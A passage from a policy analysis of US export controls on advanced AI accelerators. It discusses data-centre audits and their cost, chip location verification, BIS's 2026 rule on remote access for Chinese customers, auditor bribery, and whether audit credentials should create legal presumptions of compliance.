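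Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months, provided that larger sites get more visits. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or $2.50 per chip, which is 0.005 per cent of the purchase price. The implied cost of roughly $3,000 per inspection looks low for an expert's trip to a foreign data centre, though auditors might find less expensive methods. Even if inspections cost ten times as much, they would add only 0.05 per cent to the price of a chip each year.

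The detection rate is less reassuring, because smugglers don't choose chips at random. Suppose auditors picked sites in proportion to the number of chips they held and never missed a diversion. In six months they would make 420 visits. A site with 7,100 of the million chips would have a 95 per cent chance of a visit, but a site with 500 would have only a 19 per cent chance. At the average price that Grunewald's estimate implies, those 500 chips would be worth about $25 million. Auditors would need to visit small sites more often than their size suggests, especially new ones with unfamiliar owners.

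BIS would need an estimated 6 to 14 full-time staff to run the programme effectively. That is a small team for a programme involving 840 inspections a year per million chips, more than half as many checks as BIS now makes for everything it controls.

BIS could introduce the scheme by making an auditor a condition of each export licence. Or it could create a licence exception, which would let companies export chips without the licence they normally need if an approved auditor monitored the chips.

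The licence exception resembles the voluntary arrangement for federal purchases but avoids its worst weakness. An importer that declined an auditor could not fall back on a free certificate. It would have to wait for a government licence, which it might not get. Firms would therefore have a reason to volunteer, and those that didn't would get more scrutiny than those that did.

### Location checks inside the chip

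Some checking could happen without a visit. A server in a known place can send the chip the same kind of signing challenge that proves its identity, and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow the area. The method works only if nobody can extract the chip's secret key and use it elsewhere.

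Conditional export controls would reward such features without requiring them. BIS could, for instance, offer faster licences for accelerators with location verification. Designers would have a commercial reason to develop the feature, and customers who objected to it could buy other chips and apply for an ordinary licence.

If location checks were optional, smugglers would buy chips without them. The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would make the checks compulsory for exported advanced chips. As introduced, it would also require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved to an unauthorized location. The changes BIS announced in November 2026 don't include a location-check requirement.

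Cost is less of an obstacle here than for cheap voltage regulators, because the export rules concern accelerators that cost tens of thousands of dollars. But a location check can't show who is using the chip.

### Customers who never touch the chips

A Chinese company that can rent an accelerator in Malaysia doesn't have to smuggle one. Such rentals were generally legal for years. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power remotely wasn't an export, and confirmed this in 2014.

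BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, narrows that freedom. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced AI chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is a total TPP of 12 million, or about 570 chips at January's limit of 21,000 each. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence to continue.

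According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS applies the threshold to the combined total of data centres that share work over a network. If a Chinese company rented 300 of these chips in each of two linked centres, it would exceed the limit, but an auditor who visited only one centre would find nothing wrong.

The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or posts to users. An auditor might therefore need to know who each customer is and what they are computing. Auditors can't learn what customers are computing by counting servers, and customers may refuse to let a private firm examine their work.

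The rule separately requires a licence for exports of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Shipments to American companies' own data centres there are exempt if the exporter reports them.

Smuggling is probably substantial, though its size is uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers probably took more than 100,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has reportedly trained models on smuggled Nvidia chips. House Democrats are seeking records on whether US officials mishandled a diversion investigation in Singapore involving Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

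BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so the threshold and the treatment of linked sites may change. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which raises some doubt about how much say BIS would have over a scheme it was supposed to run.

### How exports differ from federal purchases

Suppose the firm with the AI server wins a second customer, a data centre company in Malaysia. A provenance credential would be of little use for this sale.

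| | Sale to a US agency | Sale to the data centre in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Main fact to verify | Which companies made the chips | Who has the accelerators and who uses them |
| Can the fact change after the check? | No, for the same chips | Yes, at any time |
| Who might lie? | A supplier | The customer |
| Which chips matter most? | Cheap parts around the accelerators | The accelerators |
| Where is the evidence? | Suppliers' records and packaging plants | The data centre and its customer records |
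| If the check was wrong | The firm can replace the chip | The chips may be in China for good |

A data centre's credential might be wrong a week after the auditor leaves, unlike the credentials many regulators use. The operator could also borrow servers from another site for the day of the visit. An auditor can guard against borrowing by checking the chips' identities against the exporter's shipping records, but only if the operator lets it power up and test the machines.

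The auditor also needs permission to be there. The host government may object to foreign inspectors, as China did when it refused visas to the Senate staff investigating counterfeit parts. A local verifier would have easier access but might face pressure from the authorities or a powerful client. The importer's contract could give auditors a right to enter at short notice, and BIS could treat any refusal as a reason to stop further shipments.

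Smugglers can also afford large bribes. Suppose one offered an auditor $1 million to ignore a diversion. If BIS rechecked 20 per cent of the auditor's work and caught 90 per cent of the diversions in that sample, the auditor could expect to profit from the bribe unless the penalty exceeded about $5.6 million, which a small audit firm probably couldn't pay.

Another difference is that an honest mistake doesn't make a firm liable for false claims, but an exporter that mistakenly ships without a required licence can face a civil penalty. A federal appeals court accepted this approach under an earlier export law in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993). Only criminal liability requires a wilful violation. A presumption that the exporter had been careful would therefore not defeat the civil case, though care can reduce the penalty.

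Other export rules, including the November rule on data centres, depend on what the exporter knew. A credential could help under these rules, but "knowledge" includes an awareness that a violation is highly probable. If the customer in Malaysia was founded last month and wants to pay double the market price, an auditor's certificate shouldn't be enough to establish that the exporter lacked knowledge.

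BIS has more legal freedom than the FAR Council because it writes the licensing rules and can generally change them without first asking for comments. It could therefore create a presumption or an exception quickly, but exporters couldn't rely on it to last. BIS closed the transistor-count routes to designers in five more countries less than two years after creating them.

### Would a presumption protect honest exporters or smugglers?

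A presumption of compliance would help honest exporters. The server firm can't station an employee in Malaysia for the life of the machines, and it can't be sure when it has asked the customer enough questions. If a credential from an accredited auditor settled whether it had asked enough, the firm could sell with more confidence and would have a reason to prefer customers who submit to audits.

But a smuggler would value the credential too. A front company could run a genuine data centre for six months, pass its first inspections and then use the credential to order far more chips than it needs. Exporters would have less reason to question the size of the order. The presumption would protect them while the company diverted the chips, and rebutting it later wouldn't recover the chips.

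A general presumption that an export was lawful because the customer had a credential would therefore do more harm than good. A narrower presumption makes sense for fixed technical facts that a checker can measure, such as how powerful a chip is. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule already does something similar with transistor counts, and the January rule could do the same with laboratory results.

A licence exception would be a better reward than a legal defence for verifying the chips' destination and users. The customer in Malaysia could receive chips without a separate licence for each order as long as the audits continued, up to a cap that applied until it had built up a record. BIS could withdraw the exception as soon as an auditor found servers missing, which would stop the next shipment even if the last one was gone. The exporter would still have to act on red flags, but BIS could promise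 a lower civil penalty if the exporter had relied on an accredited auditor and reported problems promptly.

BIS could also reverse the presumption when an inspection fails. If an auditor asked to see 50 particular accelerators and the data centre could show only 40, BIS would presume that the other ten had been illegally diverted until the operator accounted for them. An honest operator should have a repair record or return receipt for each missing chip, but it might occasionally lose the paperwork, so BIS should first pause new shipments and impose penalties only after an investigation.
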